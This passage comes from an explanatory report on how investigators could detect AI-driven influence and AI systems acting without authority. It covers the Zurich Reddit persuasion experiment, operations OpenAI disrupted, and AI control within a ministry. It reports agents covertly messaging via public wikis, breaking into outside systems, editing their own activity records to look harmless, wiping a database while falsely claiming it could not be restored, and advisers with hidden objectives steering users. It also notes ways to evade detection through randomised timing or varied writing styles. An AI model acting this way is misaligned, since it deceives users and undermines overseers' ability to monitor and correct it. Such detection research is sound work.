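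Although that range is narrow for a survey, it is wide compared with the margins in the three states that decided the election. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each. The vote estimate alone therefore can't quite rule out an effect large enough to matter, although the estimate is in the opposite direction. Eady and colleagues conclude from all their findings together that the Twitter campaign is unlikely to have had more than a minor influence on individuals.

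Eady and colleagues also list several limits of their study. They knew which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. Exposure to the Russian posts was not random, so people with many of them in their feeds may have differed from others in ways the survey missed. Twitter has never explained in detail how it identified the Russian accounts. The study covers only Twitter, not Facebook or the hacking of political opponents. They also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which damaged trust in the election. If so, investigators who exaggerate an operation's effect can add to it.

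### What AI changes

Repeated text used to reveal coordinated accounts, because writing a thousand different comments took a lot of work. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues already expected operators to use language models to paraphrase their messages. They looked at hashtags partly for this reason, reasoning that a campaign with a fixed target would keep the same hashtags however much its wording varied.

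In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect operators to go well beyond paraphrase. They warn that operators could use "swarms", groups of AI agents that work together and adapt their behaviour to imitate human interaction. They cite research in which readers rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by people. They also say that the eventual impact of swarms is not predetermined.

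In the consultation example, a swarm could evade the test of coordination if software gave each of the 12 accounts its own style and posted its comments at random times in the evening. The 66 matching pairs would almost certainly disappear, and the analyst would find only the four or five accidental ones. All 12 accounts would still ask for the same change to the rules, but so would honest supporters of that change. Similar wording is also becoming weaker evidence of coordination, because honest people who ask the same chatbot to polish their comments may end up sounding alike. Investigators would have to rely more on evidence that is harder to vary, such as how the operator registered and paid for the accounts. They would also need that evidence to tell whether software was running the accounts, since people sometimes pose as AI.

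An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich gives some idea of how hard such accounts are to notice. The researchers used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Over about four months up to March 2025, their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments there without telling users that AI had written them. Some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of rape. For some comments, the researchers first used a second AI model to guess the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person.

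Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments earned deltas three to six times as often as the human average, and that users never raised the suspicion that AI had written them. The researchers revealed the experiment themselves by telling the forum's moderators once it was over. The moderators told the users in April 2025 and complained to the university, Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers agreed not to publish. Deltas are better evidence of an effect than view counts, but they record only what users said about a single argument at the time, in a forum for people who have asked to be persuaded, and they don't show that the new opinions lasted.

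### The operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026

AI companies hold evidence that social media platforms lack, because operators who use a chatbot leave a record of their requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that the company found among ChatGPT users.

The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through a fake persona called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The centre employed local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what it published seemed to be these employees' own research. Checks for AI-written text or bots would have raised little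 suspicion about that work, because real people had done it in good faith and the deception was about who ran the centre.

The operators gave themselves away by using ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for a superior. These reports may overstate the operation's effect, because people who report to a boss have a reason to boast. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

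One of the operators' claims had outside support. They said that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. None of the first five operations it exposed had scored above 2 as of May 2024, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

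The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, which they offered to editors under seven invented names. Small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of these articles, and OpenAI rated this part of the operation Category 4. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments. These drew little engagement, and OpenAI rated that part only Category 2. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI has exposed 30 operations in two and a half years and found that those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI can count only operations that used its models and that it caught, so this pattern might not hold for more careful operators.

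These ratings also describe reach. The quotation from the Polish politician shows that the forged email spread from Lima to Europe, but it doesn't show that anyone in Peru or Poland thought less of Ukraine afterwards. Eady and colleagues could look for such changes in 2016 only because YouGov had questioned the same people before the campaign.

An investigator at the ministry would usually have even less to compare. Suppose the 12 accounts belong to one large supplier, and the ministry drops its limit a month after the consultation. Account records could prove that the supplier organised the comments, and the official file would show when the rule changed, but neither would show what the ministry would have done without the comments. A single decision has no comparison group, so measuring effects on official decisions needs its own methods. A draft from before the consultation might help.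 If it had already removed the limit, the comments probably made no difference. If it had kept the limit, the comments could have caused the change, but so could a shortage of bidders or a phone call from the finance minister.

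## What traces would an AI system acting without authority leave?

Investigators can draw on decades of past cases when they study hackers and propagandists, but for AI systems that act without authority they have had to start mostly from expert opinion. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in computer security, AI safety and open-source intelligence (analysis of information available without secret collection or legal compulsion). They asked what traces such a system might leave and who could find them.

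Bollinger and colleagues base their work on two threat models. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and copies of itself. In the second, which they call institutional compromise, an institution gives an AI system legitimate access and the system goes beyond what anyone intended. Their example is a defence ministry whose logistics system begins to reroute supplies based on its own assessment of threats. The system gives plausible reasons when officials ask, and nobody grasps how dependent the ministry has become until war breaks out and forward positions run short of supplies. The power-seeking agent takes the covert agent route, while institutional compromise is mostly the delegation route with some concealment. Bollinger and colleagues consider institutional compromise the nearer danger because AI systems already have the abilities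 it requires.

The paper, published in June 2026, said that nobody had yet confirmed a rogue attack by an AI system. That changed in July, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper's ratings of 12 possible traces came before the break-in, so they record what experts expected to work. The table groups ten of these traces by who is best placed to see them and gives an innocent cause for each. The other two, public databases of AI incidents and the security records of software vendors, are places to look for traces.

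| Who can see it | Trace | Feasibility | Value | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Users' transcripts of AI systems disobeying or manipulating people | High | High | Ordinary errors, jokes, forgeries |
| The public | Code and leaked keys in public software repositories | High | Medium | Careless programmers |
| The public | Recurring names, phrases and choices of web host | Medium | Medium | Authorised agents built on the same model |
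| The public | Activity that never pauses | Medium | Low | Scheduled scripts |
| The public and the institution | Drift in purchasing, budgets and contracts | High | Medium | A new policy, a merger of suppliers |
| The institution | Work far more thorough or skilled than the task needs | High | High | An employee with an AI tool |
| The institution | Plausible explanations that hide what a system does | Medium | High | Honest but wrong explanations |
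| The institution | Strange sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium | Software faults |
| The institution and model providers | Traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Everyday use of AI |
| Cloud providers | Unexpected connections or copies of a system | Low | High | Backups, automatic scaling |

### Traces in public

In late August 2026, two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, were searching the web for unauthorised activity by AI agents. Reuters reported that they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents belonged to OpenAI and were supposed to be working on a test of web research. They had worked out that they could edit public wikis and used them to exchange messages about the test.

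Agents that run on the same model and have the same task tend to make similar choices, so finding traces of one can help people find others. Volunteers searched other sites for the odd names and stock phrases they had seen on the German wiki. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), they traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell which company's agents were responsible. Mandiant had similarly linked a cluster of activity before it named Unit 61398 as the source. A person who runs a wiki could also explain thousands of strange edits more simply as spam.

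The largest body of public evidence comes from the Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for posts that included a screenshot of an AI system's behaviour or a link to the conversation. They were looking for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that the system's developers or users do not share, and for related behaviour such as open disobedience.

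Shaffer Shane and colleagues' search for October 2025 to March 2026 returned about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored these out of 9, instructed to be conservative and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one, although the evidence might be partial or the behaviour minor. 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging duplicates and removing experiments, the researchers were left with 698 incidents, of which 516 scored exactly 5.

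No case scored 9, and one scored 8. In that one, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which had called for nothing like this.

Two human experts rated 52 posts to check the model's scoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70 and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. The model did well on these posts, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues had picked them to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, and genuine cases are rare among the full 183,420. If the model wrongly passed one post in 400, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms.

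The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents to 319. A steady rate of false alarms couldn't explain this, because the number of posts to be scored rose only 1.7-fold and general complaints about AI only 1.3-fold. Greater use of AI agents could explain it. If five times as many people gave agents access to their files in March as in October, five times as many would have incidents to report, even if the agents behaved no worse. The Observatory has no figures for use. It also relies on X users noticing something wrong and caring enough to post about it. Some screenshots may be fakes that the model failed to detect. Users also can't report deception they haven't noticed, so the method will tend to miss the AI systems that are best at scheming.

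AI-written wording in official documents is another public trace, but much weaker evidence. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or modified nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% of the text in corporate ones. They inferred these shares from changes in how often certain words appear across a whole collection, which doesn't identify individual documents. The figures are two years old and probably too low by now, but even a much higher share would be little evidence of control, because a press officer who asks a chatbot to tidy up the announcement of a decision has handed over only the wording. A low share wouldn't rule out control either, since an AI system could settle every contract in a ministry where clerks write all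 the letters themselves.

### Records inside the institution

The clerk, a hacker or the AI system might have used the clerk's password to change the scoring rules. To find out which, the ministry can check its telemetry, the records that computers keep of their own activity. Timing looks promising as a clue, because working hours helped to identify Chinese hackers and software doesn't need sleep. Several people whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed mentioned an AI agent that had worked on a public code repository for 56 hours without a break.

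The three experts who compared timing with other kinds of behaviour all doubted that it was a useful sign. Human attackers have long randomised their timing to avoid detection, and an AI agent could do the same or act only during office hours. It might also look normal without trying to, if it did the job in ordinary steps at an ordinary pace. Other interviewees found timing useful, though they expected agents to get around it.

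All three put more trust in clues from what the intruder produces. Human attackers have limited time and energy, so they usually do the minimum. One expert suggested that a person might disguise a single function in a program, while an AI agent would disguise the whole codebase. Another sign is skill out of proportion to the goal, such as using a state intelligence service's techniques for something trivial. The Hugging Face intrusion showed this sign, since the models were trying to solve a test exercise.

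Three opinions are weak support for a ranking. Also, excessive thoroughness is evidence that an AI system did the work, but not that it acted on its own initiative. If the clerk told an AI agent to favour a cousin's firm, the changes to the rules might be just as elaborate.

Whatever clue the ministry relies on, it needs logs that the suspect couldn't alter. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The institute declared a security incident because its general monitoring, which did not depend on the agent's own account, had picked up unusual network traffic. Bollinger and colleagues recommend similar protection inside a computer, where the core of the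 operating system can record every file a program opens and the agent cannot easily tamper with that record. Unusual traffic often has a harmless cause, though, such as a software update or a new backup service. A security engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said "we never really succeeded at that" about years of work on automatic alarms for odd behaviour.

Security logs are of little use on the delegation route, where every login is authorised. Bollinger and colleagues suggest reading the institution's paperwork for three kinds of change:

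- Purchases go to fewer and fewer suppliers. This could happen if the system's scoring rewards something that one supplier happens to offer and nobody corrects it.
- Spending drifts away from the stated strategy, as it might if officials approve each recommendation separately and never add them up.
- Amendments to the system's own contract widen its scope a little at a time, because it works well and extending it is easier than hiring people.

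Outsiders can often obtain these records through procurement databases, company filings or freedom-of-information requests. Many go back decades, so an analyst can compare the years before and after the system arrived. But each change can also have ordinary causes. Two suppliers may merge, a new minister may have new priorities, or a ministry may widen a contract after careful thought.

A comparison within the ministry can rule out some other explanations. Suppose the AI system scores bids for roads and medical equipment, while officials still score everything else by hand. The five largest suppliers in each group used to win 30% of the spending. Three years later, their share is 50% where the system does the scoring and 32% elsewhere. A recession or a ministry-wide policy should have affected both groups, so the gap of 18 percentage points needs a cause specific to roads and medical equipment.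 The system is a plausible cause, but so is a merger of two road builders. Even if the analyst can rule out the merger, the comparison shows at most that the system influenced spending, not whether officials could have chosen differently.

### Traffic to cloud and model providers

A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that the most capable AI models need at least 8 to 16 specialised processors, and some need 72 or more, so only a few companies run them at scale. An agent using one of these models can open files and click buttons on an ordinary laptop, but whenever it has to reason, it sends a request over the internet to one of these companies. It can limit its activity to office hours to blend in, but it cannot avoid sending these requests if it depends on a provider's model. The director called monitoring such traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available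 today".

In the ministry, a server that only stores old contracts should never contact a model provider, so even a few requests from it would be worth investigating. Requests from the programmers' office would not be suspicious, because programmers use AI all day. Bollinger and colleagues accept that traffic volume alone is not a reliable signal, and that only unusual scale or timing stands out. An agent's cost may not stand out either, since they estimate that a very active one might generate five million tokens (fragments of words) a day for about $75.

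They present this as a method for outsiders, but an outsider would normally need help from someone who can see the traffic. The ministry can see which of its computers contacted a provider. The provider can match the requests to an account and a payment, and can often read their logged text, although some providers let business customers switch off that logging. The method also works poorly when the agent belongs to the model's own developer, because its requests are then expected.

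An agent could avoid the providers by running a model that anyone can download. One software engineer described the models that fit on a home computer costing less than $5,000 as "really not that smart". To run a better one, an agent would have to rent or hijack larger machines. The company that owns them might notice a strange account, an unexplained bill or copies of the same software starting up in several places, although legitimate cloud software also copies itself when demand rises. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of spotting unauthorised copies as low from public data but high if regulators had access to the providers' records.

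### The developer's own records

A developer that runs its own agents can see their instructions, everything they did and usually the reasoning they wrote down. If an agent planned to hide something, that reasoning might include the plan in plain words. But someone still has to review the records. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in July 2026 and found six, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems.

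These traces can also be hard to interpret. In one of the six runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, and that this was "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. An investigator who saw only the model's actions would conclude that the break-in was deliberate, but the instructions make it look closer to a reckless mistake. The Institute therefore asked what the instructions in that summer's incidents had contained.

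Developers also decide what outsiders see. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the activity only after Reuters had reported it. But some of the experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed suspected that companies encourage dramatic stories about AI because they make the product look powerful.

### From traces to a warning level

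During the Cold War, intelligence agencies drew up lists of what to watch for before an attack, such as troop movements, so that they would recognise the signs in time. The Institute for Security and Technology applied this method to AI in February 2026. It distinguishes an indicator, meaning a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, from an indication, meaning documented evidence that it has occurred. Its seven indicators are:

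- scheming: pursuing unwanted goals covertly while appearing to comply;
- manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight;
- deception: creating false beliefs through false statements or omissions;
- self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions, money or help beyond what the system is allowed;
- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal, because in training it led to the same results as the right one;
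- model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

One incident can involve several of these. The coding assistant that wiped a production database, for example, also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. The Institute classed this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The assistant may instead have been mistaken about the backup and filled an empty table with test data, which would leave much the same traces.

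The Institute's warning scale combines where such behaviour appears with how much of it there is:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across several real incidents; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
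| 4 | Widespread real incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs on a large scale |

In February the Institute took no position on the current level. On 6 August it assigned Level 2 to the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It said it did so because the behaviour had spread from tests to real systems and because all the incidents involved the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

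The Institute's own analysis seems to support a higher level. It found three indicators in the malicious code case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and the scale lists three indicators in a single case under Level 4. Similar incidents with models from two companies also seem to fit Level 3's consistent pattern. But the UK institute found no evidence of harm in the malicious code case, and the incidents were not widespread. The scale joins its criteria with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear how many an incident must meet. Careful analysts could defend Level 2, 3 or 4 on the same facts, so the level is a poor trigger for any automatic response.

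A clearer scale would still depend on somebody noticing the incidents. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their agents after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what the systems can do. The seven indicators also cover only the behaviour of AI systems. If the ministry's officials sign whatever an honest, obedient and well-tested system drafts, the system might show none of the seven indicators, and the ministry could be at Level 0 even though nobody in it is making decisions.

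## How can anyone measure who really decides inside an institution?

Political scientists have long argued about how to measure power. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed a definition that researchers could test: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every car to keep to the right. American drivers would all comply, but he would have no power over them, because they keep to the right anyway. A policeman who makes the traffic turn does have power over the drivers, because most of them would otherwise have gone straight.

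Dahl expressed this as a difference between two probabilities:

power of A = (probability of the outcome if A acts) − (probability of the outcome if A does not act)

Suppose a road builder wins 70% of the contracts for which the ministry's AI system recommends it. If it would have won 70% of them without the recommendation, the system has no power over those awards. If it would have won only 20%, the system's power is 50 percentage points. The ministry can get the actual win rate from its files, but it has to estimate what the rate would have been without the recommendation.

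### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that humans reject or change. It is easy to calculate, so an investigator is likely to start there. In the ministry it is 2%, or 40 of the 2,000 files, and two very different situations could produce that figure:

- Officials study every bid, disagree with the system on 40 files and override it on all 40. No award goes against their judgement.
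- Officials would disagree on 400 files if they studied the bids, but they override the system on only 40. The other 360 awards follow the system.

Dahl ran into a related problem when he ranked US senators by how often the Senate voted the way they wanted. A senator who guessed which side would win and then joined it would rank near the top without having influenced anyone. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. An AI system that has learned from officials' past decisions may also match their choices without influencing them. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Such a leader would agree with nearly everything the system produced even though the system had decided very little, but its support might make the leader harder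 to talk out of a mistake.

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux recommends tracking how often people override the system, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks the system covers. A trend is more useful than a single figure, but a falling override rate can also mean that the system has improved. Decision time is less ambiguous. An official who opened a 60-page bid 40 seconds before signing the award did not read it, though this doesn't show which bidder the official would have picked after reading it.

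### Sealing the human choice first

The ministry can estimate Dahl's second probability with an experiment:

1. Officials receive the bids without the system's scores and record their own choice where the system cannot read it.
2. The system makes its pick. The ministry sets aside the files on which the two agree, since those cannot show whose view prevails.
3. A random draw divides the remaining files into two groups. Officials see the system's recommendation and reasons for one group and never see them for the other.
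4. Officials make a final decision on every file, and the ministry counts how often the system's pick wins in each group.

Suppose the ministry does this with 600 files and the choices differ on 120. It shows officials the recommendation in 60 of these cases and withholds it in the other 60. The system's pick wins 51 times when officials see the recommendation (85%) and six times when they don't (10%). By Dahl's measure, the recommendation's power over these awards is the difference between the two rates, 75 percentage points.

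The six cases matter because people also change their minds on their own. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found that researchers' ratings of the same idea shifted over time. Without the second group, the ministry would have attributed ordinary changes of mind to the system.

The override rate would have shown almost none of this. If officials had seen the recommendation in all 120 cases and followed it 85% of the time, they would have chosen the system's pick in 102 of them. With the 480 files on which everyone agreed, the final decision would have matched the recommendation in 582 of 600 files, an override rate of 3%. A ministry whose officials simply shared the system's opinion would have a similar rate.

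Even 75 points could be the effect of good advice. The ministry could check by asking independent evaluators to compare the two bids in each of the 60 cases without knowing who chose which. They might prefer the system's pick in 40 cases and the official's in 20. If officials had followed the system in 38 of the 40 and 13 of the 20, they were to some extent telling good advice from bad. If they had followed it in 34 of the 40 and 17 of the 20, which is 85% of each, the quality of the advice made no difference to them. Officials followed the system in 51 cases under both patterns, but the second suggests habit, fear of the override form, or officials who can no longer judge a bid.

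The experiment probably understates everyday deference because it makes officials form a choice and write it down, when normally they might just sign. Deference may also differ from the average on the awards that matter most, so the ministry should calculate the result separately for large contracts.

### A trial with professional analysts

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a similar experiment in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate from data whether an advice service had made farms more productive. The participants then recommended whether a fictional cooperative should expand or end the service. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure the crop per hectare or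 per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

In Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. Participants did not know this. The agent had a hidden instruction to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

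On the analytical choices, participants went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In Dahl's terms, they chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. This is not directly comparable with the ministry's 75 points, because the trial compared an agent arguing for one option with an agent arguing for the other, while the ministry's figure compares a recommendation with no recommendation. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

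The agent's position on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, and the data are compatible with no effect. However, the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, an investigator who examines only the final decision will miss most of an agent's influence. Anthropic has found that users of its coding agent decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This division of labour may be less safe than it sounds, because decisions about how to do the work in the trial strongly influenced what was recommended, and the ministry's scoring rules could have the same effect.

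The 86% is weak evidence that participants gave up control, because both options were defensible and they risked little by going along. The agent was also useful. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses people did without the agent and 6% of those they did with it. Someone who lets a competent colleague choose between two defensible options is still in charge. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. The trial is good evidence that an agent can settle open questions for experts, but it does not show whether those experts would have followed the agent into an obvious mistake.

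*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a smaller, related experiment in which 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with the help of an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid work. Experts more often broke the task into pieces and checked the agent's output, and they finished less as a result. An institution that rewards speed might therefore promote the people who check least.

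The participants' own accounts were a poor guide to the agent's influence. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People also do this without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment that gave estate agents listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices swayed the professionals as much as they swayed students, but the professionals largely denied the influence, which the students admitted. The ministry's officials are likely to tell an investigator sincerely that they make up their own minds, so interviews alone could be misleading.

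### Options that never reach the official

The sealed-choice test can fail if the system has already narrowed the options. If officials choose from a shortlist of four that the system drew up, their sealed choice will be one of those four, even if they would have preferred the bid it ranked ninth.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised this kind of objection to Dahl in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), arguing that researchers who study only open disputes overlook the power to stop a dispute from arising. In one of their examples, an unhappy academic resolves to speak out at a faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps from fear of seeming disloyal, so the minutes would show no disagreement. The kind of agenda control that matters for AI is power over which options reach the people who decide. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls it practically invisible, because people do not know about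 the options that an AI system has left out.

The ministry still has the bids that the system rejected, so an auditor can put some of them back. Each contract attracts twelve bids, and the system rejects eight. For 100 contracts, the auditor picks one of the eight at random and adds it to the shortlist unmarked, so officials choose among five bids. If they choose the restored bid in about 20 of the 100 contracts, it does as well as the average bid on the list, and the system's shortlist is no better than one drawn at random.

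A result of three in 100 can understate how often the shortlist left out a bid that officials would have preferred, because the auditor restored only one of the eight rejected bids for each contract. If each contract had at most one rejected bid that officials would have preferred to the shortlisted ones, a random draw would find it an eighth of the time, so three successes would imply that about 24 contracts (8 × 3) had such a bid. The auditor can check that estimate by showing officials all twelve bids for a smaller number of contracts.

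An audit of this kind cannot restore a bid that nobody submitted. A firm that has lost five times may stop bidding, and if the AI system also writes the specifications, it can rule out a whole type of product before any firm responds. When an AI system drafts policy options for a minister, there may be no rejected options for an auditor to use. The auditor would then need people who have not seen the system's work to write their own list of options, and could test whether the minister chooses any of them.

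Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that A can also have power over B by shaping what B wants, so that B never objects. Critics asked how anyone could distinguish this from real contentment. Lukes relied partly on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where a single company dominated, waited until 1962. The comparison suggests what Gary might have done without the company, though the cities also differed in other ways.

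The sealed-choice test could find the least disagreement where the system has influenced officials most. Officials who have worked with the system for five years may have come to weigh price against delivery time exactly as it does, in which case their sealed choices would match its picks. To check for this, the ministry could give the same bids to officials from a similar body that has never used the system. If they choose differently, the system may have changed the standards of the ministry's officials, although training and local needs could also explain the difference.

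AI advice can shift preferences in the short run. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Participants rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and some of these also used established influence tactics. The biased advisers moved preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants still called one type of biased adviser helpful and 79% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The experiment could detect the shift because it recorded preferences beforehand and had a neutral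 adviser for comparison, both of which an institution lacks if it starts measuring after its AI system arrives.

### Counting who can carry a vote

Many institutions decide by committee, where one member's power depends on who else agrees. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) analyzes this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a five-person panel that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

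Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking, over time, the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They identify three ways AI can reduce human power. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part, as when the ministry cuts its panel from five officials to three. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the groups that decide. The third way, agenda control, can leave the panel's membership unchanged.

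Banzhaf's measure, an older one, uses coalitions to calculate each member's share of power. To calculate it, one goes through every possible combination of members voting yes and counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the motion passes with that member's support and fails without it. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used the measure in 1965 to show that votes and power can differ greatly. On the board of Nassau County, New York, the town of North Hempstead had 21 of 115 votes but could never affect a result, because any two of the three largest members had a majority and none of those three could reach one with only the smaller members' support.

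If AI systems hold two of the five seats on the ministry's panel and always vote together, they have half the voting power, and each of the three humans has a sixth. The AI pair is critical when exactly one or exactly two humans join it, and each of these can happen in three ways, for a total of six. Each human is critical in two combinations, with the AI pair alone or with the other two humans alone, so the three humans together are also critical six times. If the two AI seats voted independently, all five seats would have equal power and the AI systems would hold 40%. Two copies of the same model might well vote alike without any plan to do so.

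| Panel with majority voting | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in the smallest one, counting the AI seats as one | AI share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | None |
| Three humans, two AI seats voting together | 4 | 2 | Half |
| Two humans, three AI seats voting together | 1 | 1 | All |

Adding a third AI seat raises the share from half to all. The last row also shows the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. That structure is not alarming in itself. A jury that must be unanimous has it, since its only minimal coalition is the whole jury, and so does a ministry where the minister decides everything alone. The danger depends on who is in the coalition and whether anyone can change the rules.

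Counting seats can give a misleading picture of who decides. If one of the three humans in the second row signs whatever the AI pair supports, the pair effectively has a third vote, and the panel has reached the last row even though most of its members are still human. Seat counts can also overstate the AI pair's power. Banzhaf's method treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but if the three humans always agree with one another, they can always outvote the AI pair 3–2, and the pair decides nothing. An AI system that only advises the panel has no seat and scores zero, however closely the members follow its advice. Investigators therefore need evidence about behaviour, such as results from the sealed-choice test, to tell which coalitions are really decisive.

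The mathematics also cannot show that the end state would be permanent. Boudreaux expects it to be for practical reasons: the AI systems would have to give the power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they set minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions, much as developers already assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack. An audit would have to examine the institution as well as the model, since the same model could be an adviser in one ministry and the effective majority in another.

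### Switching the system off

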